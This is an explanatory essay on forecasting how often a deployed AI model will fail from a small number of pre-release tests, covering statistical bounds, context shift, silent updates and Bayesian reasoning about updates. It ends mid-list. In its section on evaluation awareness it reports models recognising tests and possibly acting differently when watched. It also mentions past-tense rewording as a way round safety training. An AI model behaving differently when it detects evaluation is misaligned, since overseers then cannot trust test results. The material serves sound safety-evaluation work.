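# Forecasting the risk of a deployed AI model from a small number of pre-release tests when the system changes after release

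## What a pre-release risk forecast claims and what it assumes

A pre-release risk forecast predicts, before an AI model's general release, how often or how badly the model will fail once people use it. Developers test the model on hundreds or thousands of inputs, grade what it does, and use the grades to predict failures after release, when deployed models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). Drug regulators face a similar problem when they judge rare side effects from small trials, and the basic statistics are the same. Forecasting is harder for AI models because providers keep changing them after the tests.

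A failure is any output or action that a fixed grading procedure identifies as the kind the forecast concerns, such as usable instructions for a weapon or a lie about what a tool returned. The failure rate is the share of uses, for example conversations or single replies, in which a failure occurs.

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test conversations without a failure and will handle a million conversations a day after release. The test result allows its developer to make a claim about the failures to expect, but a weaker one than "no failures" suggests.

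### The zero-failure bound

Write p for the failure rate. One test conversation comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The developer has seen 3,000 clean conversations in a row, so the useful thing to know is which values of p would have made that a surprise. Call it a surprise if the chance was below 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

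p ≈ 3/n.

With n = 3,000, this upper limit is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, more than 95% of tests this size would produce at least one failure. Since 0.1% of a million is 1,000, a test with no failures is consistent with anywhere from zero to 1,000 failures a day. The limit doesn't provide an estimate of where in that range the true number lies.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to public safety tests. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. Passing all 2,100 prompts of the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's audit lowers the bound to 0.14%. Kaur also calculates that a model failing once in 1,000 uses has a 59.4% chance of passing 520 tests without a failure, and one failing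 once in 10,000 has an 81.1% chance of passing 2,100. A model with that lower failure rate would pass all of the 3,000 tests above about 74% of the time, and would then fail 100 times a day.

The developer would need three million tests without a failure to lower the ceiling to one failure a day. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use the same figures in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to argue that rare behaviour matters at scale. A model that receives a million queries a day and has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each produces one harmful output a day on average.

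*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure probability, assuming independent queries and fixed operating conditions. Only the fixed conditions are needed for this average. Dependence between queries affects how much the count varies from day to day. The result also depends on the definition of failure, so the paper repeats the calculation with three: harmful outputs alone, harmful outputs plus any non-refusal, and both of those plus gibberish.

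In the tests themselves independence does matter, and test authors often break it by writing many prompts from one template. Kaur applies a standard survey correction, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike their results are. If the 3,000 tests came in families of ten with ρ = 0.1, they would carry roughly the information of 1,580 independent ones, and the ceiling would rise from 0.1% to about 0.19%. (Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the bound is a rough device; a proper treatment models the correlation directly.)

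A forecast can also be based on the wrong unit. In its model card for Claude 2, one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive responses, so a forecast needs the rate per response. Outsiders cannot calculate that rate from the card, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

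### The failure rate as a sum over contexts

So far p has been a single number. In use it is an average over very different situations. A model's context is everything it receives before it responds: the conversation so far, its instructions, any files, the results that tools return. Some contexts almost never lead to a failure and others often do. If w(c) is the share of uses that take place in context c, and q(c) is the probability of a failure there, then

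failure rate in use = Σ w(c) × q(c),

where Σ means adding up over all contexts.

The same expression describes the tests, with other numbers in it. Let v(c) be the share of context c among the tests, q₀(c) the failure probability of the system that the developer tested, and q₁(c) that of the system people later use. The forecast error then splits exactly into three parts:

true rate in use − estimated rate = [Σ v(c) q₀(c) − estimated rate] + Σ [w(c) − v(c)] q₀(c) + Σ w(c) [q₁(c) − q₀(c)].

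The expression in the first bracket is sampling error, the chance error from running only n tests. The sum containing w − v is context shift, the difference between the mix of contexts in testing and in use. The sum containing q₁ − q₀ is system change, meaning that the same context now leads to failure more or less often because someone has altered the model or the software around it.

More tests reduce the sampling error but not the other two errors, and the 3/n bound covers only sampling error. A developer who reads it as a bound on failures in use has to assume that the tests are a representative sample (w = v) and that the failure mechanism is stable (q₁ = q₀). Jones and colleagues explicitly assume a representative sample. They distinguish failures that tests miss because use is on a larger scale from failures that tests miss because use is different, and design their method for the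 first kind.

A small example shows how much a forecast depends on these assumptions. Suppose a model is used in only two contexts. It fails once in 100,000 conversations when answering ordinary questions, and once in 100 when working on a user's files through tools. At the time of testing, file work makes up 1% of both the traffic and the tests. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.011%, so a run of 3,000 tests has a 72% chance of finding no failures.

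| Situation | Share of file work | Failure probability in file work | Failures per million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| At testing | 1% | 1% | 110 |
| Users take up file work | 10% | 1% | 1,009 |
| Provider changes the file tool | 1% | 10% | 1,010 |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10,009 |

When users take up file work, failures rise ninefold, to slightly above the 0.1% ceiling, although the model's weights are the same as when it passed. If the provider instead changes the file tool and the model fails more often with the new version, the daily total is nearly identical. That total alone therefore can't show whether to run new tests on the new mix of uses or undo the tool change. If both changes happen, their effects multiply. Each alone would add about 900 failures, but together they add 9,900. About 8,100 of those arise only from the combination, and how many are attributed to the users' habits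 and how many to the tool depends on which change is counted first.

Without some assumption linking test contexts to real ones, passing every test puts no upper limit on a model's failure rate in use. Kaur proves this with an extreme case in which all the failures occur in contexts that the tests almost never sample but users encounter nearly all the time. Nobody expects a mismatch this extreme in practice, but real traffic does change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal variation among the reasons that past conversations may not match future ones.

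### Why tests are few and unlike ordinary use

Each test requires running the model and judging the result, and the judging often takes more resources. OpenAI says that measuring a new type of undesired behaviour also requires building a new evaluation, and that someone must first know what harm to look for. Testing with human attackers is even slower. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert as a single trial if the expert adapts each probe to the previous reply, because the probes are not independent.

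The problem is worse when the context is rare. In its work on how ChatGPT handles sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 3,000 messages would include none of these about 74% of the time. Even if the model mishandled every such message, the overall failure rate would rise by only 100 per million messages, but all 100 failures would affect people who may be in a mental health emergency.

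A failure can also be rare for a single input, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may refuse a question one time and answer it the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that one fixed input produces a failure its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues put 313 plainly harmful questions to five models, without any tricks to get round a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. The 74% includes questions that went wrong only once in 10,000 tries, so it is not a failure rate, but it shows that one clean answer is poor evidence that a question is safe. The experiment took more than three million responses per model.

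Because evaluators can run only a few tests, they focus on cases where they expect the model to fail. They write prompts by hand, invent scenarios, or collect real conversations in which an earlier model failed. This is a sensible way to learn whether a model can fail. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and an acceptable one once in ten. If the campaign finds no failure, it provides as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 failure-free prompts from a passive benchmark aimed at a one-in-1,000 failure. A rate forecast needs both q(c) and w(c), though, and these tests give only an idea of q(c) in some hard contexts. They don't measure w(c), how often those contexts occur.

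Kaur compared prompts from two popular adversarial collections with 9,089 real queries from a public archive of chatbot conversations. By a measure of shared vocabulary, the adversarial prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The archive mostly records ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the collections resemble what real attackers send. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, calls the difference between pre-release results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". One of its examples is that rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training.

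A model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and this may change its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) separates the ability to recognise a test from any tendency to act on that recognition. It scored 12 models on how well they told transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and they scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every traditional test category as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style wording and requests for a file called solution.py made many of the tests recognisable.

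Evaluation awareness can bias a forecast in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it believes it is being watched, or badly because it believes a simulated action has no consequences. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, but also a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' remarks about being tested have little effect on what they do. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested. In the terms of the sum, evaluation awareness is a form of context shift, because a question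 that looks like a test is a different context from the same question asked by someone who needs the answer, even if the topics match closely.

One approach is to draw the tests from real traffic, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does by replaying past conversations and having an unreleased model write the next response. This brings the mix of contexts closer to real use, but the simulation can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

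### What can change after release

The "model" that answers a user is made up of several parts, most of which the provider can replace without changing the product's name. The served version is the exact combination of parts in use at a given time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the possible changes into layers.

The model layer is at the bottom and consists of the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. A provider may train the weights further, train a smaller model to imitate the larger one (distillation), or store the weights less precisely to save memory and time (quantization). A change to this layer can in principle alter the failure probability in every context.

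The system layer surrounds the model's weights. It includes the standing instructions that precede each conversation, classifiers that block some inputs or outputs, retrieval components that fetch documents, the tools the model may call, limits on how much computation an answer may use, and the rules that decide which model gets which message. Changes to this layer can affect only some of the system's responses. A new retrieval source matters only where the model draws on retrieved text, and a stricter filter may remove failures on one subject without affecting others. Some of these changes also alter what the model receives, which makes them resemble context shift. They count as system change because the provider made them, whereas context shift comes from users and the outside world.

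Routing can change a system's behaviour substantially without changing any model's weights. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, announced a test of a safety routing system (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a different model for individual messages. A failure rate measured on the default model would no longer describe those conversations, which are among the most important for a safety forecast to get right. Routing may well have lowered the failure rate, but a forecast from the earlier tests would still be wrong.

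The remaining layer Abraham and Bucknall describe is the product surface. A model with the same name can behave differently in a chatbot than in the programming interface that other companies build on, and a service may switch models mid-session. They call a change at any layer a silent update if it alters behaviour without public disclosure tied to a named version and date, and they have built a Silent Updates Scorecard to grade what providers disclose.

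The released system can also differ from the tested one from the first day. Developers often test a bare model and then release it inside an agent, a program that lets the model plan, call tools and act over many steps. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, and warns that testing a model alone gives an inaccurate picture of how it will behave as an agent. If a developer hopes to keep the rate of a behaviour below 0.1%, a discrepancy of that size would far exceed any sampling error from 3,000 tests.

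### Rates, worst cases and trends

Forecasts differ in the quantity they predict, and a developer can get one right and another badly wrong. A rate forecast predicts the share of uses, across all contexts, in which the model will fail. A worst-case forecast predicts either the chance of at least one failure in a very large number of uses or the probability that the most dangerous input among them will produce a failure. It suits harms for which a single failure would be a catastrophe. A trend curve fits a line to the results of earlier models or dates and extends it to later ones, so it can predict a new model's results before anyone has tested it, provided the past pattern continues.

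## Mathematical results on carrying test evidence across an update

Long before language models existed, engineers used short tests to forecast rare failures in aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems, and later in self-driving cars. Their mathematics is easiest to follow if we start with a system that never changes, then change the contexts in which people use it, and then change the system itself.

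### How far a clean record reaches

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the probability that a program that has run for s hours without a failure will run for another t hours without one. The result is for an observer who starts with no opinion about the program's quality.

Assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. A program with rate λ survives s hours with probability e^(−λs), so s clean hours make high rates less believable in that proportion. If the observer began by treating all rates alike, the updated belief about λ has density s × e^(−λs). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours over that belief gives

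P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × s e^(−λs) dλ = s/(s + t).

When t = s, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of lasting another year.

Nearly the same formula holds for separate conversations. If an observer initially considers all failure rates equally likely and then sees n clean conversations, the probability that the next m will all be clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the developer with 3,000 clean tests, that probability is about 50% for the next 3,000 conversations and about 0.3% for a day with a million.

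Littlewood and Strigini considered much stricter targets, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for civil aircraft systems. An observer with no prior opinion must see a billion hours without failure before the chance of another billion without failure reaches one half. Prior knowledge can make up for a shorter test, but the conclusion then rests almost entirely on that knowledge. Someone who will test for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours must believe nearly that much before testing. Very reliable products do exist, but it is hard to know in advance that a product is one of them. The American Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned this from long use of many copies, and that evidence isn't available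 when someone is deciding whether to release.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, calculated the testing time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

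Littlewood and Strigini also examined reliability growth models as a possible shortcut. Engineers fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate as they remove bugs, then extend it to the latest corrected version, which nobody has tested yet. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because frequent bugs appear early and programmers fix them first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

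These figures depend on the target and on the speed of testing. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second each, would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same mission target. Language models are closer to this favourable case because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once, although judging the outputs still takes time. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes a constant failure probability. They note that if the probability varies with time, testers must estimate a curve instead of one number, which takes even more tests.

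In a widely cited 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) restates and extends their results. American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three from the zero-failure bound, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% safer, allowing for some deaths, would take about five billion miles. Both figures assume that the car and its driving conditions stay the same, but manufacturers normally keep updating a car while they test it.

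### When the tests may be correlated

The survey correction that Kaur applies to families of similar prompts needs a value for the correlation, which testers often have to guess. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, treat the correlation as unknown, along with the failure rate x. They model it with r, the probability that a test fails if the previous one failed. If r = x, the tests are independent and n clean results have probability (1 − x)^n. If r = 1, every test repeats the outcome of the first, so n clean results have probability 1 − x and the whole run counts as a single test.

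A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), shows that a long enough run of tests without failures can lower an assessor's confidence that the system is safe, if the assessor gives any weight to positive correlation between test results. A simplified version with three hypotheses shows how this happens. It uses the paper's required ceiling of one failure in 10,000 and its 75% starting belief that the true rate is no higher than one in 100,000. The other two starting beliefs are illustrative.

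| Hypothesis | Belief at the start | After 30,000 clean tests | After 300,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails once in 100,000, independent tests | 75% | 84% | 27% |
| Fails once in 10,000, independent tests | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Fails once in 10,000, all tests alike | 10% | 15% | 73% |

Confidence in the good system rises at first, because the clean tests rule out the combination of a bad system and independent tests. But even the good system should fail about three times in 300,000 tests, so if no failures appear, the more likely explanation is that the tests can't reveal them. Salako and Zhao suggest that the test inputs may be unrepresentatively easy or that the method of judging outputs may miss failures. Both are concerns for language models, where another model often does the grading. Salako and Zhao also find that, in some cases, a few failures among many successes support more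 confidence than a perfect score, because they show that the tests can detect failures.

This problem doesn't arise for a system that might contain no faults at all, because a faultless system would produce an endless clean run. Salako and Zhao apply this exception to simple nuclear protection software. An assessor who starts with 70% belief in a faultless system and 10% in positive correlation ends at about 87.5% confidence, however long the clean run. They don't extend the exception to self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and the exception is no more plausible for a language model that sometimes answers harmfully when sampled 10,000 times.

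### Use in contexts that the tests left out

Suppose now that the system stays fixed, the 3,000 tests fairly represent 99% of its use, and the other 1% comes from contexts that the tests left out entirely, such as a kind of task that users discovered after release. The tests put a ceiling of 0.1% on the failure rate in the familiar contexts. In the new ones, nothing rules out a failure every time. The ceiling for all use is therefore

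0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% = 0.099% + 1% = 1.099%,

or about 1.1%. For a million conversations it rises from 1,000 failures to 10,990, and the untested 1% of use accounts for 10,000 of them. More tests of the familiar contexts can't bring the ceiling below 1%.

A few tests in the new contexts help far more. If 30 tests drawn at random from that 1% of use show no failures, the ceiling on the failure rate there is about 9.5%, and the overall ceiling falls to about 0.19%. The overall ceiling has 90% confidence because it combines two ceilings, each with a 5% chance of being too low. The hard part is knowing that the new contexts exist and sampling them fairly.

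If the contexts were present in the tests but have become more common, the limit depends on how much more common. If no context's share of use, w(c), is more than k times its share of the tests, v(c), then

Σ w(c) × q(c) ≤ k × Σ v(c) × q(c),

so the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate under test conditions. The tenfold growth of file work in the earlier example makes k = 10 and raises the ceiling from 0.1% to 1%, although the actual rate was only 0.1009%. The guarantee is loose because it has to allow for the possibility that all the failures occur in whichever context grew most.

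In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is. The bound above avoids that problem by comparing only frequencies. A developer can estimate k by sorting live traffic into categories, but only if conversations within each category are as likely to go wrong as they were in the tests.

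### Ten updates

Now suppose the mix of contexts stays fixed but the provider updates the system, and the developer starts with 95% belief that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The zero-failure bound alone does not justify such a belief, but an observer who initially considered all failure rates equally likely would have almost exactly this degree of belief after 3,000 tests without a failure.

Suppose also that the developer is 99% sure of each update that it makes nothing worse. The old ceiling is sure to hold after ten updates if it was correct at the start and none of the ten did any harm. The chance that at least one of these eleven conditions fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound:

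5% + 10 × 1% = 15%.

The guaranteed belief is therefore 85%. If the eleven doubts were independent, it would be 0.95 × 0.99^10, or 85.9%, so assuming independence adds less than one percentage point. The belief could be as high as 95% if the doubts overlapped completely, for instance because updates are harmful only when the original test was also misleading. The union bound gives no guarantee after 95 updates, which a provider making one change a week would reach in under two years.

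The other 15% has no upper bound. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can increase a program's unreliability without limit, while most growth models assume that every fix works or average out the harm from bad ones. The only way they saw to regain high confidence after a fix was to run the changed program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix.

An update that is "no worse" on average can still increase risk if the mix of uses changes. Suppose that a model fails in 0.1% of conversations of every kind, and that coding makes up 10% of its use. An update raises the failure rate in coding to 0.4% and halves it elsewhere to 0.05%, so the overall rate falls to 0.085%. If coding then grows to half of all use, the overall rate rises to 0.225%, more than double the original figure. The old version would have stayed at 0.1% under any mix. A developer who expects the mix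 to change therefore needs the stronger assumption that the update does not raise the failure probability in any context.

### Reasoning from partial beliefs

The union bound takes the starting 95% belief as given. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, calculates such a belief from test results and whatever prior knowledge the assessor can defend. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. Few people could justify one, so analysts often choose a convenient distribution, which adds unexamined assumptions.

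Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much the amount of testing required can depend on the prior. They calculate how many demands software must handle without failure to give a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46 correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the requirement is 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges of failure rate, and assumed the least favourable distribution within those ranges, the requirement rose to 46,861. The uniform prior behind the one-half result for an unchanged program is therefore a less neutral assumption than the phrase "no opinion" suggests.

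Zhao and colleagues apply the method to cars, and it has four steps.

1. The assessor states a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε". Here ε is the engineering goal, which is stricter than the ceiling b that the assessor wants to establish. For a car, the belief might rest on simulations and on a simple backup system that can bring the vehicle to a safe stop.
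2. The assessor considers every complete prior that agrees with this statement. There are infinitely many.
3. A theorem identifies the prior that leaves the least confidence in the ceiling after the tests. With no failures, it has only two points. The 90% sits exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 10% sits just above b, where a system violates the ceiling but is hardest to distinguish from one that respects it.
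4. Bayes' rule, applied to this prior, gives the lowest confidence that the evidence permits.

If θ is the initial confidence in the goal and n the number of clean tests, then

confidence in the ceiling = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

If the ceiling on the failure rate is 0.1% and the goal is 0.01%, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal needs about 830 clean tests to become 95% confident that it is under the ceiling. The zero-failure bound requires 3,000. An assessor who starts out 10% confident needs about 5,700. For showing that cars are as safe as human drivers, with a goal a hundred times stricter, Zhao and colleagues calculate 69 million miles for the confident assessor and 476 million for the doubtful one, compared with RAND's 275 million.

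The saving is real only if the 90% confidence is justified. The method also requires many more miles than the classical one when failures occur. To claim that cars are 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths, the confident assessor would need 79 billion miles, while the classical method needs five billion. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

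Using one worst-case prior for every purpose is also a mistake. The prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a ceiling differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that swapping them produces overoptimistic answers. A developer who wants both a ceiling and an expected number of daily failures has to do the calculation twice, once with each prior.

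### Before and after a change

The same reasoning extends to updates if the prior covers two unknown rates, X for the old version and Y for the new. Regulators already use such arguments informally. Makers of medical devices argue that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, and European railways have a similar test. Zhao and colleagues describe their model as the first statistical model of such questions for self-driving cars. It covers a move to a new city as well as a new software version, so the same mathematics applies to context shift and system change.

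The assessor now states two beliefs: with confidence θ, the old version met its engineering goal, and with confidence φ, the new version is no worse than the old (Y ≤ X). A second theorem again finds the least favourable prior, which has three points:

- with probability θ + φ − 1, both versions sit exactly at the goal ε;
- with probability 1 − θ, both sit at the ceiling b, and count as violating it;
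- with probability 1 − φ, the old version was nearly perfect and the new one sits at the ceiling, and again counts as violating it.

The last of these lowers the guaranteed confidence in the new version because it fully accounts for every clean test of the old version, and those tests give no information about the new one. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, the first probability is zero, and so is the guaranteed confidence in the new version.

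In the main example, the old car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver when θ is 90%. The table shows how many miles the new version must then drive without a death to reach the same confidence. The last column rescales the example to a language model with a ceiling of 0.1%, a goal of 0.001% and about 750 clean tests of the old version.

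| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further clean miles for the new car | Further clean tests for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million | about 200 |
| 80% | about 170 million | about 1,900 |

If the assessor is certain that the new car is no worse than the old one, all the old evidence carries over. At 99% confidence, the new car has to drive more than a quarter of the original test distance. At 80%, it has to drive more than twice that distance, even though the assessor has the old record and thinks the update is probably harmless. Zhao and colleagues argue that the two assessments start from different knowledge, so this result doesn't show that the assessor would do better to discard the old evidence. The assessor had 90% prior confidence that the old car met its engineering goal, but knows only that the new car is probably no worse than the old.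 An assessor who could directly defend 90% confidence in the new car would need 69 million miles for it, the same as for the old one.

A better record for the old version does not always help the new one. If we are initially 99% sure that the new car is no worse than the old one, about 93 million clean miles by the old car would be enough to accept the new one with no further driving. Far beyond that, the number of miles the new car must drive begins to grow again. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old car was nearly perfect, which makes it harder for the new car to be no worse. The small initial doubt about the update therefore grows as the old car's record improves. The union bound misses this effect because it treats the 99% as fixed. The difference is tiny in the main example, where with no new miles the theorem gives 93.9% confidence and the union bound gives 94%.

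### Improved versions and staged release

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises several later papers that vary the assumptions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that a change to a vehicle was an improvement, and use the vehicle's safe operation before the change to argue that it is safe afterwards. A related paper adds the assumption of some prior confidence that the software has no faults, and finds that evidence from earlier operation can then help when data on the changed version are scarce. That extra assumption is hard to defend for learned systems.

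Bishop and colleagues take a different approach called confidence bootstrapping. A manufacturer releases the vehicle in stages and links each stage to a guaranteed minimum chance of operating without failure for a limited period. Safe operation in one stage then supports moving to a larger one.

The formula s/(s + t) gives a rough idea of what staging can achieve. After 3,000 clean conversations, a developer who wants a 90% chance of a clean next stage can open the model to 333 more. Each later stage can be 11% larger than the last, as long as every conversation so far has been clean. Reaching a total of a million takes about 55 stages, and the chance that all of them are clean is only 0.3%. Staging doesn't change the failure rate, but it lets the developer stop at the first failure, when relatively few people have used the model. If the developer updates the model between stages, the earlier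 conversations count towards the next stage only to the extent that the new version is no worse.

The records from each stage must also be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two failures of each kind. A coarser log that records only the total would show four failures, and the monitor could have missed anywhere from zero to four dangers. Salako and Muhammad prove worst-case bounds for both kinds of log and find that coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously.

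This matters for updates because a new version might exchange one kind of failure for the other while the total stays the same. The proposed log records the software version and driving conditions for each decision, so an assessor can avoid mixing data from before and after a change. For some entries, someone also has to judge what would have happened otherwise, such as whether there would have been a crash if the monitor hadn't braked. Similarly, when a filter blocks a chatbot's reply, someone has to judge what the user would have done with it.

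### Can anyone know that a learned system is no worse?

All of these results require φ, the belief that an update does no harm, as an input. This belief could come from the track record of earlier updates. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past uses. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, ten harmless updates in a row support 92% belief that the eleventh will be harmless, and 99% belief requires 98 in a row. This assumes that the next update resembles the earlier ones, which Littlewood and Strigini think is probably untrue of software projects. It also assumes that someone has established that each earlier update did no harm, which is difficult when the failures in question are rare.

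Testing the new version directly would show whether the premise holds, but would also make the premise unnecessary. The premise saves work only if supporting it takes less work than a full retest.

A system's general tendency to improve is poor evidence about its latest update. Zhao and colleagues had earlier fitted growth models to 51 months of data on how often Waymo's self-driving cars handed control back to a human driver, and the models predicted future handovers well. They still advise against basing safety decisions on such predictions. A falling trend doesn't mean that every update is an improvement, and the forecast that matters is the one made just after the latest change. If that change greatly raised the failure rate, the model's prediction would stay the same until the next failure came unexpectedly early. Handovers are also a poor measure of danger, partly because better driving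 software can make the supervising human less alert.

Support might instead come from the structure of the system. Littlewood and Strigini note that designers in conventional engineering change one part, show by tests that the new part is better than the old, and use a model of the whole system to conclude that it has improved. Some changes to an AI service come close to this. A filter that can only replace a model's reply with a refusal cannot make that reply more harmful, even if no one understands the model. The filter can still increase needless refusals, and it can change the rest of the conversation, because a user who is refused may rephrase the request.

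A similar argument for cars rests on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by ordinary methods and leave unchanged while the learned software evolves. One weakness, as Zhao and colleagues point out, is that the subsystem's success rate depends on which mistakes reach it, and an update to the learned software changes the mix of mistakes. Similarly, a filter that stops 99% of one model's harmful replies may stop a smaller share of its successor's, even if the filter is unchanged.

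When a provider changes a model's weights, the model's opacity is a serious objection to carrying evidence over. Nobody can inspect a large learned model and list the contexts that a round of training has affected. Littlewood and Strigini explained why a change being small offers little reassurance even in ordinary software, which programmers can at least read. Software has no smooth relation between input and output, so failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events. On this view, any value of φ for a retrained model is a guess, and using it in a theorem only makes it look rigorous.

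Zhao and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that machine learning makes failure probabilities harder to estimate, and they describe a sound argument that every update makes a learned driving system safer as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". They suggest that support might come from sources such as simulator tests before each release, libraries of regression tests (stored cases that every new version must pass) and restrictions on the training process. They reply that ignoring relevant knowledge also has drawbacks, and that a conservative method shows how much difference each doubt makes. An assessor who can defend only 80% belief learns that the new car needs 170 million miles, and one who can defend very little gets a guarantee of zero. The old version was just as opaque, and the case for testing it did not depend on understanding how it worked.

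That reply justifies the calculation but not the belief it depends on, and for retrained weights the objection seems stronger than the reply. How much this matters depends on how rare the failure is. For a ceiling of 0.1% on the failure rate, a developer can avoid the dispute by running 3,000 new tests on every version. A ceiling of one in a million would require three million tests after each update, and a developer who can't run that many has to rely on a value of φ that nobody yet knows how to justify.

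## Experiments that extrapolate from common failures to rare ones

A developer who can't run millions of tests can still try to learn more from each one. An ordinary test records a single answer to a single input as a pass or a fail. Suppose one question gets a harmful answer from a model once in 50 tries, and another does so once in a billion. One answer to each will almost always give two passes, which doesn't reveal the difference in risk. With 500 answers to each, the riskier question will produce about ten failures and the safer one almost certainly none.

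The share of failures among the 500 answers estimates the input's elicitation probability, which is q(c) in the earlier sum over contexts when the context c is specified word for word. This probability indicates how close an input came to failing, which a pass or fail result can't. A test set with no failures may therefore still contain information about worse inputs that the model hasn't yet received.

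### A line through the ten worst inputs

Jones and colleagues use these near-failures to forecast the worst input in a much larger set. Their method has four steps.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test input.
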